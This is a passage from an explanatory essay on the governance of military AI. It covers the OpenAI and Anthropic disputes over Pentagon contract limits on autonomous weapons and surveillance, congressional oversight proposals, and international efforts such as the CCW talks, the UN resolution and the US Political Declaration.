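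The part of the agreement that OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit could allow some weapons that Anthropic's would not, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI argued that it had other protections, including control over how its models ran and its own engineers working with the Pentagon.

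Suppliers can enforce such terms only if they learn of misuse, a concern raised in the March letter from Mark Warner and five other senators to AI companies. In October, a bipartisan group of senators addressed the issue in a bill. It would require the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress might then learn of misuse that a contractor had noticed, but the reporting requirements would not help if the company could not see what people typed into its model on a secret network.

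### Should a supplier limit a government?

The Pentagon argues first that AI companies are not accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a programme, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Elected officials have already decided by law what the armed forces may do, so in the Pentagon's view a company that adds its own conditions is in effect making policy for the country. The Air Force does not ask an aircraft manufacturer which targets its jets may bomb, and by the same reasoning it should not need an AI supplier's approval.

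Suppliers' limits also pose practical problems. An officer using four models would have to remember four sets of conditions. Terms such as "fully autonomous" have no agreed definition, and the military would not want to call a supplier during a missile attack to ask whether an interceptor counts. A supplier might also change its conditions after the military has come to depend on its product.

Anthropic answered that the law permits uses that the technology cannot yet handle safely. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, but Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to run them. The company knows better than a purchasing officer how Claude fails. On surveillance, the government can lawfully buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of these records into profiles that no team of analysts could compile. Anthropic thought the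 law did not yet account for that ability.

A company is normally also free to decide what it sells. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else, as it did. This makes the designation harder to defend than the refusal to sign. Someone who believes that no supplier should restrict a government could still think that losing the contract was enough of a consequence. The Pentagon replies that Claude could remain inside its other contractors' products, so ending one contract would not have ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic.

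The dispute mattered less to people living near targets than its prominence suggests, because neither of Anthropic's limits covered decision support. Under the terms the company wanted, Claude could still summarise intelligence, rank a thousand sites and draft their target folders, as long as a person made the decision. Anthropic's engineers may have been right about autonomous weapons, but the limits would not have changed the thousand-target day.

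Congress could make much of the argument unnecessary by passing the Senate committee's proposed bans on domestic tracking and on lethal force without appropriate human judgement. These largely overlap with Anthropic's conditions and would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. The meaning of "appropriate" would still be open, but legislators and courts could argue about it instead of a contracting officer and a company's lawyers.

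### International proposals

In negotiating rules for military AI, governments have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly called for a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The eleven guiding principles they produced in 2019 are not binding and cover lethal autonomous weapons rather than software that suggests targets to people.

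In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which does not bind states. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to report on the risks and opportunities.

The ICRC wants new law for autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. For decision-support systems, it mainly explains what existing law requires, above all that people must make the legal judgements themselves. Governments often take its views seriously but are not bound by them.

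The United States produced the most specific text on decision support, the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which expressly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They committed to test systems rigorously, use methods that auditors can examine, and reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve the systems. Applied seriously, these commitments would have required much of what the Senate committee proposed in section 1647. But the declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties.

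The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, supported a non-binding "blueprint for action" calling for appropriate human involvement in the use of military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

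Europe has binding laws on AI, but the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI does not cover national defence.

That leaves the law of armed conflict, which binds every state but has no rules specific to AI. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets counts as any of these, and neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. Customary law still requires both countries to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible changes with the tools available. If Maven can now find the date of the newest picture in every target file within seconds, a commander can no longer easily claim there was no time to check the date.
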